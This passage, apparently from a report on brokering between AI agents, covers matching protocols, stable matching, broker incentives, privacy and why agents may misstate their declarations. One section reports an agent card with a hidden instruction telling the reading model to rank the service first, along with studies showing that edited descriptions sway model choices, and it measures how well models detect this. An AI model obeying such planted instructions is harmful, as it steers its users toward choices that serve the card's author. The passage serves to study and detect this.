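A current proposal replaces the concept hierarchy with embeddings. *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft from May, describes a gateway that receives a request without a destination and finds agents to handle it. The agent that issues the task is called the leader, and an agent that carries it out is called a partner. In the laptop market, the buyer's agent would be the leader.

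Both agents first register an identity and exchange credentials with the gateway. The seller's agent also publishes a profile of its functions, the kinds of intent it handles, its input and output formats, its performance and its resource limits. A registration lasts for a set time, 3,600 seconds in the draft's example, and the gateway removes agents that do not renew it.

The buyer's agent then sends a signed request with an objective, usually as an embedding, and fields for constraints, budget, context and priority. The gateway removes partners that don't meet a fixed constraint, such as the budget. It scores the rest by how closely their profiles match the objective, and may adjust the order for speed or past success. In the draft's translation example, two agents pass, with confidence scores of 0.92 and 0.85. Sun and colleagues do not prescribe a scoring method, so two gateways could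 rank the same sellers differently.

The gateway signs the ranked list and returns it. The leader chooses one or more partners according to its own policy and opens an encrypted connection to each. After the task, the leader reports whether it succeeded, how long it took and what it cost, and the gateway updates the partner's record.

If no partner reaches the minimum confidence, the gateway falls back on a generalist agent. In Sun and colleagues' customer service example, a complaint that a card was charged twice goes to the billing agent, but a customer who only reports having a bad experience gets the generalist, which asks questions or brings in a human. This is sensible inside one company, but a laptop buyer has less use for a generalist that doesn't sell laptops and may be better off with a "no match" response.

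The draft is inconsistent about the gateway's role. In the main sequence it is a matchmaker, because the two agents connect directly. In the customer-service example it relays the result, and in a later diagram it forwards the request itself. An operator therefore can't tell from the draft how much of a negotiation the gateway will see. Sun and colleagues also leave most security questions to other documents, including how to check that a capability advert is genuine.

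### Searching by trust

*AI-Native Network Protocol (AINP) for Semantic Agent Communication* (Nagulapalli, 2025) adds a minimum trust level to the search. The draft, which expired in May 2026, includes a sample query for an agent that can schedule meetings. The query contains an embedding and tags, and accepts only agents with a trust score of at least 0.7, a response time of up to five seconds and a cost of up to ten credits.

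The sample agent has a trust score of 0.85, the average of its ratings for reliability, honesty, competence and timeliness. Nagulapalli gives no formula for the ratings. The score also has a decay rate of 0.977, but the draft doesn't include how often it applies. If the index multiplied the score by 0.977 every day, an idle agent would drop from 0.85 to below 0.7 in nine days. A person selling her first laptop has no record, so a minimum score would exclude her agent unless the index gave newcomers a starting score.

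*ERC-8004: Trustless Agents*, a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, defines one registry for agents' identities and another for feedback from their clients. It leaves most of the scoring to whoever reads the feedback. A broker can therefore count only feedback from reviewers it trusts, but it must first decide which reviewers to trust.

In AINP the two agents negotiate after the search, and only then does the requester send its full intent. Software may accept an offer automatically when the two prices are close enough:

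closeness = 1 − |offer − counter-offer| / larger of the two

In the sample negotiation, the threshold is 0.9. If the laptop buyer offers its maximum of 600 dollars and a seller counters with its minimum of 640, the closeness is 1 − 40/640, or about 0.94. Software that applied only this rule would accept a deal that breaks one side's limit, so it needs to check both limits before comparing the offers.

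The performance figures in Nagulapalli's draft are targets, not measurements, and at least one looks optimistic. The draft allows 2 gigabytes for an index of a million agents. A million embeddings of 1,536 four-byte numbers take about 6 gigabytes before indexing overhead, so an operator would have to compress them.

All these systems mainly match a request to a capability. LARKS and the web-service grades are based on whether the provider can do the job, and the two recent drafts add budget, speed and reputation. None of the provider adverts has a field for the kind of requester the provider prefers. The provider can refuse once the requester gets in touch, but its preferences don't affect the ranking.

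### Preferences on both sides

Two-sided matching uses the preferences of everyone involved. Suppose two buyers' agents, B1 and B2, and two sellers' agents, S1 and S2, each have the following ranking:

| Agent | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | S1 | S2 |
| B2 | S2 | S1 |
| S1 | B2 | B1 |
| S2 | B1 | B2 |

Buyer B1 prefers the lighter laptop, and buyer B2 prefers the one with the larger screen. Seller S1 prefers B2, who will collect the laptop in person, and seller S2 prefers B1, who can pay today.

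A matching is stable if no buyer and seller would both rather have each other than the partners they have been given, and nobody would rather have no partner. Without stability, agents have a reason to ignore the broker and make their own arrangements. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley, in "College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage" (1962), showed how to find a stable matching:

1. Each buyer without a partner makes an offer to its favourite seller among those that have not refused it.
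2. Each seller provisionally keeps the best offer it has and refuses the rest.
3. The refused buyers try again. The process ends when every buyer either has a partner or has run out of sellers to ask.

Here the process ends after one round. B1 makes an offer to S1, and B2 makes an offer to S2. Neither seller has a better offer, so the final pairs are B1–S1 and B2–S2. This matching is stable because both buyers have their first choice and no reason to leave, although both sellers would prefer to swap.

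If the sellers make the offers instead, S1 asks B2 and S2 asks B1. The resulting pairs, B1–S2 and B2–S1, are also stable, because neither seller wants to leave. The broker therefore decides which side gets its first choices by deciding which side makes the offers. More generally, when agents have strict rankings, each agent on the side that makes the offers gets the best partner it could have in any stable matching, and each agent on the other side gets the worst.

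The refusals matter when buyers compete. If B2 also prefers S1, both buyers make an offer to S1, which keeps B2's offer and refuses B1's. B1 then makes an offer to S2, so the final pairs are B1–S2 and B2–S1. Pairing B1 with S1 and B2 with S2 would be unstable, because B2 and S1 would both prefer to trade with each other. A one-sided search would have put S1 at the top of both buyers' lists, and whichever buyer arrived first might have got the laptop.

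The method never leaves a buyer and a seller who both prefer each other to their assigned partners. If a buyer prefers another seller to its own, it must already have made that seller an offer, and the seller must have turned it down for a better one. Sellers only replace an offer with a better one, so that seller still prefers the buyer it ended up with. This guarantee applies to the rankings the agents report, whether or not those are honest.

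A broker could combine this method with the tests of compatibility by first removing every pair that has no feasible and permissible plan. But Gale and Shapley's agents rank partners on fixed terms, while laptop prices are negotiable. Shapley and Martin Shubik dealt with prices in "The Assignment Game" (1971), where the stable outcomes have the highest total gain. Suppose the four possible sales have these gains:

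| | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 150 dollars | 120 dollars |
| B2 | 140 dollars | 60 dollars |

A broker that started with the best single match would pair B1 with S1 and leave B2 with S2, for a total gain of 210 dollars. Pairing B1 with S2 and B2 with S1 would gain 260 dollars. A ranked list for each buyer cannot show this, because the value of giving S1 to B1 depends on which match is left for B2.

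### Experiments with simulated markets

These methods assume that agents know their options and choose carefully among them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft to study how language models search, ask questions and buy. In the initial experiments, assistant agents represented 100 customers and service agents represented 300 competing businesses.

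The data were synthetic and covered Mexican restaurants and building contractors. A customer might want particular dishes and free parking. The customer's agent did not know at first which businesses could meet the request or at what price, and the businesses' agents did not know the customer's budget or preferences. All the agents connected to a central server, where they could search, send and fetch messages, propose orders and pay. They had to learn through conversation much of what an intent declaration would state in advance.

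The best models came close to the highest possible welfare, but only with ideal search results. Performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model was also severely biased towards the first proposal it received, and Bansal and colleagues estimated that this gave speed a 10 to 30 times advantage over quality. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the bias may be larger or smaller in current ones.

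A bias that large would make much of a broker's ranking pointless. If the third-best seller replies first, it may well get the sale. A relaying broker could collect replies until a deadline and present them together, although the agent might then favour whichever was listed first. Gale and Shapley's method avoids the problem because sellers hold offers provisionally, so the order of arrival does not change the result. It works only if the agents report their rankings and follow the rules.

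*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examines whether language models do so. It tests standard matching mechanisms in a market where language models make the decisions for people. It argues that the models' rationality relative to humans matters less than whether the mechanisms keep their theoretical properties when models make the choices.

*From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) studies matching without a central mechanism. It simulates a Chinese marriage market in which language-model agents see only a few possible partners, meet them at different times and learn what they want from experience, as people do in many real markets. A learning algorithm adapts to the responses the agents get. The simulation compares well with both classical and decentralised methods on welfare and stability. Having better information than the other side brings only limited gains, presumably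 because a match still needs the other side's consent.

The paper also cites Robert Axtell and Steven Kimbrough (2008), whose decentralised search produced higher average welfare than Gale and Shapley's method but did not guarantee stable matches. A broker for one-off laptop sales might accept that trade-off, because after the sale it matters little that the buyer and another seller would have preferred each other. Instability is a bigger problem in a long partnership, where an agent who prefers someone else may want to leave.

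### The broker's own interests

A broker that charges a 5 percent commission earns 28 dollars on a 560-dollar laptop and 24 dollars on a 480-dollar one. Even if the two are equally good, the broker has an incentive to rank the more expensive one first, because it earns 4 dollars more if the buyer chooses that laptop, which costs the buyer an extra 80 dollars. A fee for each introduction removes this incentive but creates another, because the broker then earns money from introductions that don't lead to a sale.

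Airlines took advantage of this kind of position long before AI agents existed. In the early 1980s, American Airlines and United Airlines owned the two leading computer systems that US travel agents used to book flights, and each system gave its owner's flights better places on the screen. US regulators banned the practice in 1984. A shopping agent that takes the first proposal it sees would be easier to steer than a travel agent, who could scroll down and compare flights.

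The drafts do little to stop a broker from steering matches. Under Sun and colleagues' protocol, the gateway selects candidates subject to "local policy", which its operator writes. The gateway signs the list, but the signature doesn't guarantee that the ranking is fair, just as a signature on an Agent Card doesn't guarantee that the card is true.

AINP openly gives paying senders higher priority. It scores each message from 0 to 1 for urgency, importance, novelty and ethical weight, takes a weighted average, and adds a bonus for the sender's bid:

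adjusted priority = priority + 0.5 × tanh(bid / 10)

The tanh function flattens out as the bid rises, so the bonus never exceeds 0.5. A message with the draft's sample scores and no bid has a priority of 0.57. A bid of 20 credits raises another message's priority from 0.22 to about 0.70, which puts it ahead of the first. Bids affect how quickly the network handles a message, not how well two agents match, but the difference may not matter much in a market that rewards the first reply.

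As safeguards, a broker can publish its ranking rule and fees, and buyers can send the same query to two brokers and compare the lists. Neither helps much if one broker has nearly all the sellers. Buyers and sellers each go where the others are, so a large broker tends to stay large even when its rankings get worse.

### What the broker sees

The broker may ask the laptop buyer for its 600-dollar limit and the seller for its 450-dollar minimum to test whether a deal is possible. It then has the whole bargaining range, which neither agent has. A dishonest matchmaker could sell one side's limit to the other. A relaying broker could buy the laptop for 450 dollars, sell it for 600 and keep the difference, while both agents treat their price as the best available.

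The broker doesn't always need to know the buyer's limit or the seller's minimum. In 1982, Andrew Yao showed how two parties can find out which of two secret numbers is larger without revealing either. The agents could use such a method to check that the limit is at least the minimum before negotiating. However, even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information. A buyer's agent that could repeat the check with different limits would find a minimum between 450 and 600 dollars in about eight attempts. AINP's limit of ten discovery queries a minute would not prevent this, so the seller would need to restrict how often the same buyer can repeat the check.

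Sending an embedding instead of text offers little privacy. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), John Morris and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct text from its embedding and recovered 92 percent of short passages exactly. In their draft, Sun and colleagues include a privacy flag and a field for an encrypted or masked intent, but they don't explain how a gateway would match an intent it cannot read.

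The broker also accumulates a history of each agent's queries. One query for a used laptop reveals little, but a year of queries could show that the owner is short of money, has changed jobs or is looking after a sick relative. An agent can limit this by sending the broker only the category and the firm limits, and keeping the rest for the other party. For the laptop, `/trade/deal`, "used laptop" and the rule about the address would be enough for a useful introduction. The agents could discuss price afterwards, though some pairs will find that they can't agree on one.

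### The price of a wrong match

A broker can introduce two agents that turn out to be incompatible, or it can fail to introduce two that would have made a deal. Paolucci and colleagues point out that loosening the criteria reduces missed matches but increases false ones, and they let the requester set the lowest grade of match it will accept.

The right setting depends on what a mistake costs. With delivery to a pickup point, the laptop sale is worth 140 dollars to the two owners together. Suppose a failed introduction wastes 10 dollars' worth of messages and time. If *p* is the chance that the match is good, an introduction is worthwhile on average when:

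140 × *p* > 10 × (1 − *p*)

This holds for any chance above about 7 percent, so the broker should introduce agents even when a good match is unlikely. If a bad match means a fraudulent seller who takes 600 dollars and sends nothing, the loss rises from 10 dollars to 600, and the chance has to be above 81 percent. An introduction based on the same pair of declarations can therefore be worthwhile when the marketplace holds the payment until delivery, but not when the buyer pays in advance.

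A single confidence threshold like the one in Sun and colleagues' draft can't make this distinction. The score is also a relative measure of how closely an intent matches a capability, so 0.92 does not mean a 92 percent chance of a good deal. To estimate that chance from the score, a broker would have to record how introductions at each score turned out and how much the failures cost. The broker may have little incentive to do this if the buyer and seller bear that cost.

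## Why an agent may misstate its goals

All the matching methods above take declarations as given. But an operator who knows how a broker uses its file has a reason to adjust what the file says. The argument has four premises:

1. A match is valuable to the agent's owner.
2. The broker chooses matches from what agents declare.
3. A false declaration costs nothing.
4. The agent, or the operator who writes its file, seeks its own advantage.

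If all four conditions hold, declarations will drift towards whatever wins matches, whether or not it is true. For example, if a seller's agent declares that it asks for an address before it quotes delivery, a broker won't match it with buyers who withhold their address. To get those matches, the operator can delete the rule from the declaration and let the agent ask for the address after the introduction.

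Each premise fails in some markets, though. The argument also depends on an unlisted premise, that a lie gets a better result than the truth would.

### When a match is worth lying for

The seller that deletes the address rule from its declaration will meet more buyers, but those who refuse to give an address before payment will still refuse. Matches with them have no value because they don't lead to a sale, and with two days to sell the laptop, the seller doesn't have time for many of them.

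*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows how much depends on this with the example of a job applicant, Sally. She knows whether her ability is high or low, but her employer doesn't. The employer wants to give her whichever of two jobs suits her, a demanding one or an undemanding one. The table shows what each job is worth to Sally in two versions of the example.

| Sally's ability | Version 1, demanding job | Version 1, undemanding job | Version 2, demanding job | Version 2, undemanding job |
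|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Low | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In version 1, a low-ability Sally would find the demanding job too stressful, so she tells the truth and the employer can believe her. In version 2, the demanding job pays better and the employer can't easily monitor her work. She therefore claims high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

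Agents have little reason to lie about much of what they declare. An agent that needs a translator from Korean gains nothing by asking for one from Finnish, so entries for language, file format or delivery area are probably honest, apart from mistakes. An agent can gain by lying when a match that is bad for one side is still good for the other, which is often true of price, urgency, quality and the handling of personal data. For example, a fraudulent seller that takes payment in advance profits from every buyer it is matched with.

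A broker can also check an agent's record of completed sales, refunds and ratings. This weakens the second premise, but less for claims about goals than for claims about competence. Two hundred good ratings show that an agent delivers what it sells, but not that its current owner has to sell by Friday.

### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send and binds nobody. A harm policy is often more than cheap talk because it can be a promise with legal consequences, which is the best objection to the third premise. A declared goal fits the definition better. A selling agent that declares it wants to sell by Friday and then turns down a fair offer can always say that its owner changed her mind.

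Even so, statements that cost nothing to make can be informative. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982) shows how this works when a sender wants to exaggerate, but only somewhat. Suppose sellers have deadlines spread evenly over the next ten days, and each seller knows only its own. Each wants buyers to think it has one more day than it does, because sellers in a hurry get low offers. But if it seems much more patient than that, buyers who need a laptop quickly will go elsewhere.

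Exact statements don't work here. If buyers took the stated deadline literally, every seller would add a day, and if buyers subtracted a day to compensate, sellers would add two. But suppose sellers can say only "within three days" or "later than three days". Buyers who hear the first statement assume the average, 1.5 days, and those who hear the second assume 6.5 days.

| True deadline | What the seller wants buyers to believe | Error if it says "within three days" | Error if it says "later than three days" |
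|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 3 days | 1.5 days | 3.5 days |
| 3 days | 4 days | 2.5 days | 2.5 days |
| 4 days | 5 days | 3.5 days | 1.5 days |

Each seller does best by telling the truth. The seller with two days left would like to exaggerate by a day, but the only exaggeration available is far too large. This depends on the cut-off. If it were five days, buyers would assume 2.5 or 7.5 days, and a seller with 4.5 days left would do better to lie.

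In the standard version of the model, where the damage from a wrong belief grows with the square of the error, each range is longer than the one before it by four times the amount sellers want to add. If sellers want to add one day, they can credibly distinguish at most two ranges, of three and seven days. If they want to add half a day, they can distinguish three, of about 1.3, 3.3 and 5.3 days. If they want to add 2.5 days or more, no statement is credible. A broker may therefore learn as much from a form with two boxes as from one that asks for an exact date.

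In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) studied millions of online bargaining interactions. Items listed at multiples of 100 dollars got offers 8 to 12 percent lower, but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. Anyone can list a laptop at 600 dollars instead of 587, so using a round price costs nothing. A round price seems to signal that the seller would take less to sell sooner, and a patient seller has little reason to copy it because the offers are lower.

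A public file also has several kinds of reader. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a second audience can make a speaker more or less honest with the first. A seller might want buyers to think it is patient but a courier to think it is in a hurry. If both read the same deadline, the seller has less reason to misstate it, because an exaggeration that helps with one hurts with the other. But a seller may be willing to tell the broker its true minimum price in private and not in a file that buyers can read.

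An operator who doesn't want to lie can leave a field blank. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells the employer, she is hired for that task and earns 2. If she says nothing, she is hired as a manager who will choose the task later, and earns 3. She keeps quiet whichever task it is, so the employer can't infer from her silence which one is worth doing.

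It is always possible that readers ignore every statement and that senders, knowing this, write whatever they like. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when interests align, because people start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. The outcome is less absurd when the statement is a field that most operators already fill with boasts. Once brokers stop reading that field, operators have no reason to fill it in carefully.

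### Two tests for a stated plan

A deadline is a fact about the sender. A declaration can also announce what an agent is going to do, and Farrell and Rabin give two conditions that make such an announcement credible:

- It is **self-signalling** if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then.
- It is **self-committing** if the speaker has a reason to carry out the plan once the listener believes it.

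Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together, and Susan says she is going to a particular restaurant. Her statement passes both tests. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she wants to go there too, and she would gain nothing by sending him to the wrong place.

Suppose Susan promises Roberto that she will work hard on a joint project. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8. Susan does better by slacking whatever Roberto does, so she has no incentive to keep her promise. She also does better if he works hard, whatever she plans to do herself, so she has a reason to make the promise even if she plans to slack, if it might persuade him.

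Robert Aumann (1990) gives a case that passes one test and fails the other. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between hunting stag or rabbits, and catching a stag takes both of them. The first number in each cell is Artemis's payoff.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis announces that she will hunt stag. The message is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by joining her and only 8 by hunting rabbits. But even if Artemis secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to believe the announcement, because she gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and 7 if Calliope competes with her for rabbits. Artemis would therefore send the same message whatever she planned to do.

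Calliope also has a lot to lose. If *p* is the chance that Artemis really hunts stag, Calliope expects 9*p* from the stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*, from rabbits. The stag is the better choice only if:

9*p* > 7 + *p*, so *p* > 7/8

A hunter needs to be more than 87.5 percent sure that the other will hunt the stag before she does the same, and Aumann argued that the other's announcement shouldn't change her mind. Farrell and Rabin find this argument persuasive in part, but suspect that in practice talk would help considerably in getting both hunters to choose the stag. Theory alone doesn't settle the disagreement, which is one reason to run experiments on agents that announce a plan and then act.

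As in a stag hunt, an agent that plans to work alone has reason to declare "This agent intends to cooperate" if its solo work yields more when its partner is busy with the joint task. An invitation to fix prices can create the same incentive, since each seller wants its rival to raise prices whatever it plans to do itself. Farrell and Rabin don't conclude that such invitations are harmless, and they note that antitrust law disapproves of them.

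### Postmen who hide their letters

Whether an agent gains by lying depends on the rules of the deal. Suppose a buyer asks three sellers for their minimum prices, and the true minimums are 450, 480 and 520 dollars. If the lowest bidder wins and receives the price it named, the first seller has a reason to name 475. In 1961 William Vickrey proposed a different rule, under which the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest price named. The first seller now gets 480 dollars whether it names 450 or 475, and naming more than its true minimum can only risk losing the sale. The buyer pays 30 dollars more than the winner's minimum in return for honest answers.

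Zlotkin and Rosenschein looked for rules like this in negotiations where agents share out work. In one of their examples, two postmen serve a ring road, say 8 kilometres long. The first has letters for two houses, 1 kilometre and 5 kilometres clockwise from the post office. The further house is 3 kilometres away in the other direction. The second postman has one letter, for a house on the far side of the ring, 4 kilometres away. Working alone, each would have to walk 8 kilometres. One trip round the ring delivers everything, so if both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who makes it, and each walks 4 kilometres on average.

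Now the first postman hides the letter for the nearest house. It seems to need only 6 kilometres for its own deliveries, so nobody can expect it to accept an 8-kilometre trip. The only efficient division left gives both declared letters to the second postman, who walks 8 kilometres, no farther than it would alone. The first postman then secretly delivers the hidden letter to the nearest house and returns.

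The lie stops paying if the postmen toss a weighted coin for the whole job. Suppose they choose the odds that maximise the product of their savings, which is a standard rule for a fair bargain. If *p* is the chance that the first postman makes the trip, its apparent saving is 6 − 8*p* and the other's is 8*p*. The product is largest when *p* is 3/8. When the first postman loses the toss, it walks 8 kilometres and passes the hidden house on the way. When it wins, it still has to walk 2 kilometres to deliver the hidden letter:

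3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 kilometres

| | First postman | Second postman |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 8 km | 8 km |
| Both honest | 4 km on average | 4 km on average |
| First hides a letter, fixed division | 2 km | 8 km |
| First hides a letter, weighted coin | 4.25 km on average | 5 km on average |

A postman can also invent a letter. In another example, both postmen have letters for the same two houses, one near and one far, and each would rather go to the near one. If one of them invents a letter for a house beyond the near one, a fixed division of the letters gives it that side of town. The lie backfires if a weighted coin decides who delivers everything. A postman who claims more work seems to save more from the deal, so it has to accept worse odds, in this case a three-in-four chance of delivering everything. If the coin picks the other postman, the one who lied has to hand over a letter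 that doesn't exist.

The agent can avoid exposure by quickly writing a real letter to the address. This is a decoy, and on some maps the agent gains from it even with the weighted coin. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, prove that whether an agent can gain by lying depends on how costs combine. In the table, *c*(X) is the cost of a set of tasks X, and each row is a special case of the one above it.

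| Domain | Condition | Example | Lies that can pay when a weighted coin decides who does all the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | *c*(X ∪ Y) ≤ *c*(X) + *c*(Y) | Postmen on any map | Decoys, and invented tasks if the penalty for exposure is too small |
| Concave | *c*(X ∪ Z) − *c*(X) ≥ *c*(Y ∪ Z) − *c*(Y) whenever Y contains X | Queries to a shared database | None |
| Modular | *c*(X ∪ Y) = *c*(X) + *c*(Y) − *c*(X ∩ Y) | Faxes, when only the connection costs money | None |

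In a concave domain, adding tasks to a list never increases the total work by more than adding them to part of that list would. A postman's domain is concave if the map has no loops, and *The case of the lying postman* shows that decoy letters never benefit a postman in that case. But hiding a task can benefit an agent, even in a modular domain, if deals can assign probabilities to any division of the work instead of always giving one agent all of it.

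These results are useful to a broker that pools deliveries or database queries, but they don't apply to every encounter. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991), in *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, found that an agent can benefit from lying when agents rearrange the same set of blocks and their goals can conflict. The guarantee for concave domains also doesn't cover bargaining over a laptop, because the buyer and seller have opposing interests in the price.

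### Refusing one partner to get another

An agent can also gain by lying under Gale and Shapley's matching method. In the earlier example, buyer B1 prefers seller S1 and buyer B2 prefers S2, but S1 prefers B2 and S2 prefers B1. When the buyers make the offers and everyone is honest, B1 gets S1 and B2 gets S2.

S1 likes B2 because B2 will collect the laptop in person. Suppose it falsely declares that it sells only to buyers who collect, which makes B2 its only acceptable partner:

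1. B1 makes an offer to S1, which refuses. B2 makes an offer to S2, which provisionally keeps it.
2. B1 makes an offer to S2, which prefers B1 and drops B2.
3. B2 makes an offer to S1, which accepts.

S1 gets B2 instead of B1. S2 also gets its first choice, without having lied, and both buyers get their second choice. This lie is particularly hard to detect because some sellers really do insist on collection, and S1's later behaviour never contradicts its declaration.

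Misstating its preferences is also risky for S1, because it requires a fairly good idea of what the others want. If S2 had preferred B2, S2 would have refused B1 in the second step, and S1 would have ended up with no buyer.

A cleverer procedure would not solve the problem. Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved that no procedure that always produces a stable matching makes honesty the best policy for every agent on both sides, whatever the others declare. These four agents are enough to show why. Their honest rankings allow only two stable matchings, so a stable procedure has to pick one of them. If it picks the one the buyers prefer, S1 gains by refusing B1, since that leaves the other matching as the only stable one. If it picks the one the sellers prefer, B1 gains in the same way by refusing S2. (Roth's own proof uses three agents on each side, because in his basic model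 everyone has to end up with a partner.)

Roth also proved that a stable procedure can make honesty the best strategy for one side. In Gale and Shapley's method, that is the side that makes the offers, so a broker can give that role to the side whose declarations it most wants to trust. *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem* (Roth, 1985) shows that when agents on one side take several partners each, as shops with many laptops to sell do, no stable procedure makes honesty the best strategy for them.

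The best objection is that few agents may be able to gain by lying. Kojima and Pathak (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, found that, under certain conditions, the share of participants who could gain by lying when everyone else is honest approaches zero as the market grows. Lee (2016) showed that in one-to-one matching an agent can gain no more than the difference between its best and worst stable partners, and that in large markets most agents are nearly indifferent between the two.

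But a marketplace with a million listings may not be large in this sense. A buyer who wants one model of laptop within walking distance by the weekend may have three sellers to choose from, which is much closer to the four-agent example.

### Descriptions written to win selection

The fourth premise, that agents and operators seek their own advantage, seems too cynical about people. Farrell and Rabin mention a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk first gained more from trade than is theoretically possible for self-interested bargainers with private information. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. Many operators presumably do too.

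However, descriptions can drift toward inflation without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose one card in ten has an inflated description, and inflated cards get 50 percent more matches than plain ones. Each month, operators copy the wording of other cards in proportion to the matches those cards get. The ratio of inflated to plain cards then grows by half every month, from 1:9 to about 1.27:1 after six months, when 56 percent of the cards are inflated. An operator who tries ten wordings and keeps the most successful one has the same effect.

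Misstating goals works only if wording influences the choice, and studies of language models suggest that it does. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable* (2025), Kazem Faghih and colleagues edited the descriptions that models read when they choose between software tools. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used a tool with a suitably edited description more than ten times as often as one with the original text. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues had models shop in a simulated store and found that small changes to a product's description could substantially increase its seller's market share. All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may be harder to influence.

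Some operators already write for such readers. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had two people independently label each of the 310 valid cards in their survey from its text alone. After discussing ten disagreements, the labellers judged 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belongs to a crypto analytics service. Its description is ordinary marketing except for an instruction telling the reader to make the service its top recommendation.

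About one card in eleven drew suspicion. The labels concern wording rather than behaviour, so a modest, well-written lie would have counted as benign. The study measures how well software detects manipulation, but not how much the manipulation changes a model's choice.

Detection depends heavily on which model reads the cards. On the 310 real cards, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 that the labellers distrusted and about 14 of the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also nearly half of the benign cards, so a broker relying on it would reject well over a hundred legitimate agents. On 260 artificial cards written to deceive, models caught between 25.8 and 92.3 percent. Even a perfect detector of boasts and hidden instructions couldn't tell from the card whether a seller's deadline is really Friday.

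### Honest misstatement

An operator can publish a false or useless declaration without meaning to mislead anyone. The declaration gap, the difference between an agent's declaration and its behavior, has at least three innocent causes.

Some goals are too vague to be accurate, like the request for a laptop that is "not too expensive". Crawford and Sobel's model predicts that a sender with something to gain will also be vague, so a reader can't tell from a vague entry whether the operator was careless or deliberately vague.

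Declarations also become outdated. If a declaration has ten entries, and each has a 1 percent chance of becoming outdated in any week, the chance that all ten are still correct after twelve weeks is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30 percent. A change of model can make several entries wrong at once. Old files stay online, such as the Agent Cards left at a path that A2A has abandoned. An expiry date limits the damage if brokers check it.

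The third cause, probably the hardest for operators to notice in themselves, is that they describe what they hope the agent does. An operator writes "never discloses a customer's address" because the agent's prompt contains that instruction, but the declaration then describes the prompt rather than the agent's behavior. Fifty test conversations without a disclosure don't justify "never", because at the usual 95 percent confidence level that result is still compatible with a leak in about one conversation in seventeen. "Instructed not to disclose addresses; no disclosure in fifty tests" would be accurate, but a broker that searches for the word "never" may rank it lower.

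Penalties for lying do little to prevent these errors, because an operator who believes the file is accurate has no reason to fear a penalty. Hopeful entries are also hard to tell from dishonest ones, even across a large number of declarations, because both are mostly wrong in the agent's favour. Stale entries, by contrast, should be wrong in both directions, since an owner's deadline can move forward as easily as back.

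## The precedent of machine-readable privacy policies

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was an earlier standard that let a website declare in machine-readable form what data it collected, for what purpose, who would receive it and how long the site would keep it. A browser could then compare the declaration with its user's preferences.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C, 1998) published a first draft of P3P in May 1998, and its director, Tim Berners-Lee, promised that browsers with P3P would "look out for the user". Version 1.0 became a Recommendation, W3C's term for a finished standard, on 16 April 2002 (W3C, 2002). According to InternetNews' *Finally, Agreement on P3P*, six of the ten most popular sites and 30 percent of the top 100 already used P3P by then. Those figures came from Lorrie Cranor, who co-wrote the standard and later helped document its failure.

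### What a site could declare

A full P3P policy is an XML file. It identifies the organisation responsible and contains one or more statements, each of which ties some data to purposes, recipients and a retention period. A shop that sells laptops might include this one:

```xml
<STATEMENT>
  <PURPOSE><current/><telemarketing/></PURPOSE>
  <RECIPIENT><ours/></RECIPIENT>
  <RETENTION><indefinitely/></RETENTION>
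  <DATA-GROUP>
    <DATA ref="#user.home-info.telecom.telephone"/>
  </DATA-GROUP>
</STATEMENT>
```

This shop collects a phone number to complete the order and to call the customer with offers. It keeps the number indefinitely and shares it only with companies that help fulfil its orders.

P3P also had a short form, the compact policy, which a site could send in a web header along with a cookie. (A cookie is a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser, often to recognise the visitor later.) A compact policy is a string of three- and four-letter codes from a vocabulary of 52. One of the most common was NOI ADM DEV PSAi COM NAV OUR OTRo STP IND DEM:

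| Element | Codes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Access | NOI | The site keeps no information identified with the visitor |
| Purpose | ADM, DEV, PSAi | Running the site; developing it; and, if the visitor opts in, research that uses an ID code instead of a name |
| Recipient | OUR, OTRo | Companies that help fulfil requests; and, unless the visitor opts out, other companies accountable to the site |
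| Retention | STP, IND | As long as the purpose requires; indefinitely |
| Categories | COM, NAV, DEM | Details of the computer; pages visited; demographic facts such as age or income |

A compact policy can contain both STP and IND without contradiction, because a site may keep some data briefly and other data indefinitely. In a full policy each statement has its own retention period, while the compact policy combines them all. Under the standard, every site with a compact policy also had to publish a full one, which was authoritative.

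### How browsers matched policies to preferences

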